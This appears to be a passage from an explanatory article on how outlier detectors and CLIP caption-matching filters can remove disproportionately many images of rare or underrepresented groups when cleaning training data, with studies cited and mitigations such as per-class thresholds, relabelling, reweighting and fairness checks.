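An Isolation Forest can score a small group as unusual just because it is small. Suppose nine blue peacocks have evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 on one coordinate, and three white ones cover the same width with the values 2, 2.5 and 3. By the formula of Zheng and colleagues, the middle blue peacock takes 5.3 cuts on average to isolate and scores 0.42, while the middle white one takes 3.2 cuts and scores 0.59. If there were nine evenly spaced white peacocks in the same range, the middle peacocks of both groups would score the same.

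In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) used simulated data to test how a group's size affects outlier detection. They made two groups of 1,000 points with equal shares of true outliers, then deleted between 1% and 80% of one group at random. As that group shrank, the Isolation Forest flagged more of its normal members, and a smaller share of the flagged points were true outliers. The local outlier factor instead flagged fewer points from the small group, whose outliers were now harder to tell from their thinly scattered neighbours, and more normal points from the large one. They also proved that the Isolation Forest makes more cuts inside the more widely spread of two equally large groups. In image collections, this would put subjects that vary a lot at risk, as well as rare ones.

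Group size matters less in the one study here that used real pictures of people. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) ran two neural-network detectors on 63,000 photographs of celebrities and other well-known people, labelled using 111 tags such as "wearing hat". For over 70% of the combinations of tag and detector, the rates at which people with and without the tag were flagged as anomalies were within a factor of 1.2 of each other. Among the exceptions, one detector flagged people with beards in one collection about 3.2 times as often as people without, while the other detector flagged them only about 1.3 times as often. Of the four possible causes they measured, group size had the weakest correlation with unequal flagging, and how badly a network reconstructs the group's pictures had the strongest. They didn't test an Isolation Forest.

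### Filters that compare images with captions

The best evidence on whose images disappear from web collections comes from CLIP filters, which work differently from outlier detectors. A CLIP filter measures the angle between the embeddings of an image and its caption, and discards the pair if they don't match well enough. It doesn't compare the image with the rest of the collection, as an outlier detector does. It therefore discards a common picture captioned "IMG_2041", but can keep an outlier such as a white peacock if the caption is accurate.

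In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied such a filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool, with the usual threshold that keeps the best-matching 30%. It kept 48% of the pairs with English text, more than for any other language. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions that named other identities. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, face-analysis software counted 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterward. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more from groups that were already scarce. A second way of estimating gender gave a smaller increase, from 26% more men than women to 39% more.

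The pattern isn't universal, since pictures that the second method classed as showing Black or Latino people passed more often than those of white people, who made up two thirds of the sample. The software's gender and race labels contain errors, and Hong and colleagues note that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, which would change their pass rates even with an unbiased filter. Still, Wang and colleagues found that CLIP filtering also reduced cultural diversity in their much larger collection, and that more data didn't solve the problem.

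An outlier detector on image embeddings would probably remove different pictures. A bad caption wouldn't affect its decisions, but it could remove a well-captioned photograph of a kitchen in a region that has few pictures in the collection. A curator who used both filters would lose images to each.

### Ways to keep more of the good images

*Scoring within classes.* In a collection with 1,000 classes, a global cut of 5% could remove all 50 images of a rare breed if they look unlike everything else. If the curator instead removes 5% of each class, the breed loses two or three. This protects rare classes but not rare members of a common class, such as the white peacock among peacocks. It also removes images from classes that contain no bad ones, as spectral signatures does.

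Livanos and Davidson suggest a separate threshold or detector for each group of people, but haven't tested either. *FairOD* (2020) introduced a detector that learns to flag groups at equal rates. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, it stayed fair when one group shrank, but flagged too many normal people when some members of a group had altered their features to resemble the other group. All these methods need a record of who belongs to which group, which web collections rarely include.

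A wolf photo labelled "husky" becomes a good training image once its label is corrected. Chhabra and colleagues mention relabelling as an alternative but tested only removal. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) relabels suspicious examples while evening out how often each group gets a favourable label. Models trained on the corrected data scored 150% higher on average on that measure of equality than models trained on the noisy labels. The test wasn't on images, and equal rates don't guarantee correct labels. Relabelling also doesn't fix off-topic images or poisoned images whose labels are already correct.

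A curator can also keep a suspicious image but give it less weight in training. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, a 2022 study of text classifiers, adapted a method that trains a model once, then gives extra weight in a second round to the examples the model got wrong. Withholding the extra weight from outliers improved accuracy on the weakest group in one dataset. The reason is uncertain, because the groups that improved contained hardly any of the outliers, and some of the outliers were annotation errors. Training methods that tolerate wrong labels, such as early-learning regularization, also keep every image.

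*Picket* (2020), a system for cleaning tables of data, includes a simple fairness test that compares the share of clean examples the filter keeps in each group. If a filter kept 98% of the clean photographs of common breeds but only 90% of those of rare breeds, the difference would be 8 percentage points. Picket kept the difference below 5 points for most of the attributes tested. Using this test on images would require a person to check a sample from each group to establish which ones are clean.

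The most direct check is to train one model on the full collection, one without the flagged images, and one without the same number of random images. Each needs several runs, because the differences between budgets in the CIFAR-10N table are often no larger than the variation from run to run. The model trained without the flagged images should be more accurate than the one trained without random images. In the ImageNet experiment, removing the memorized images gave worse results than random removal. The curator also needs separate results for rare subjects. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most influential images from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 27 points on the affected test images but by 2.5 points on average, a drop that a gain elsewhere could have hidden.
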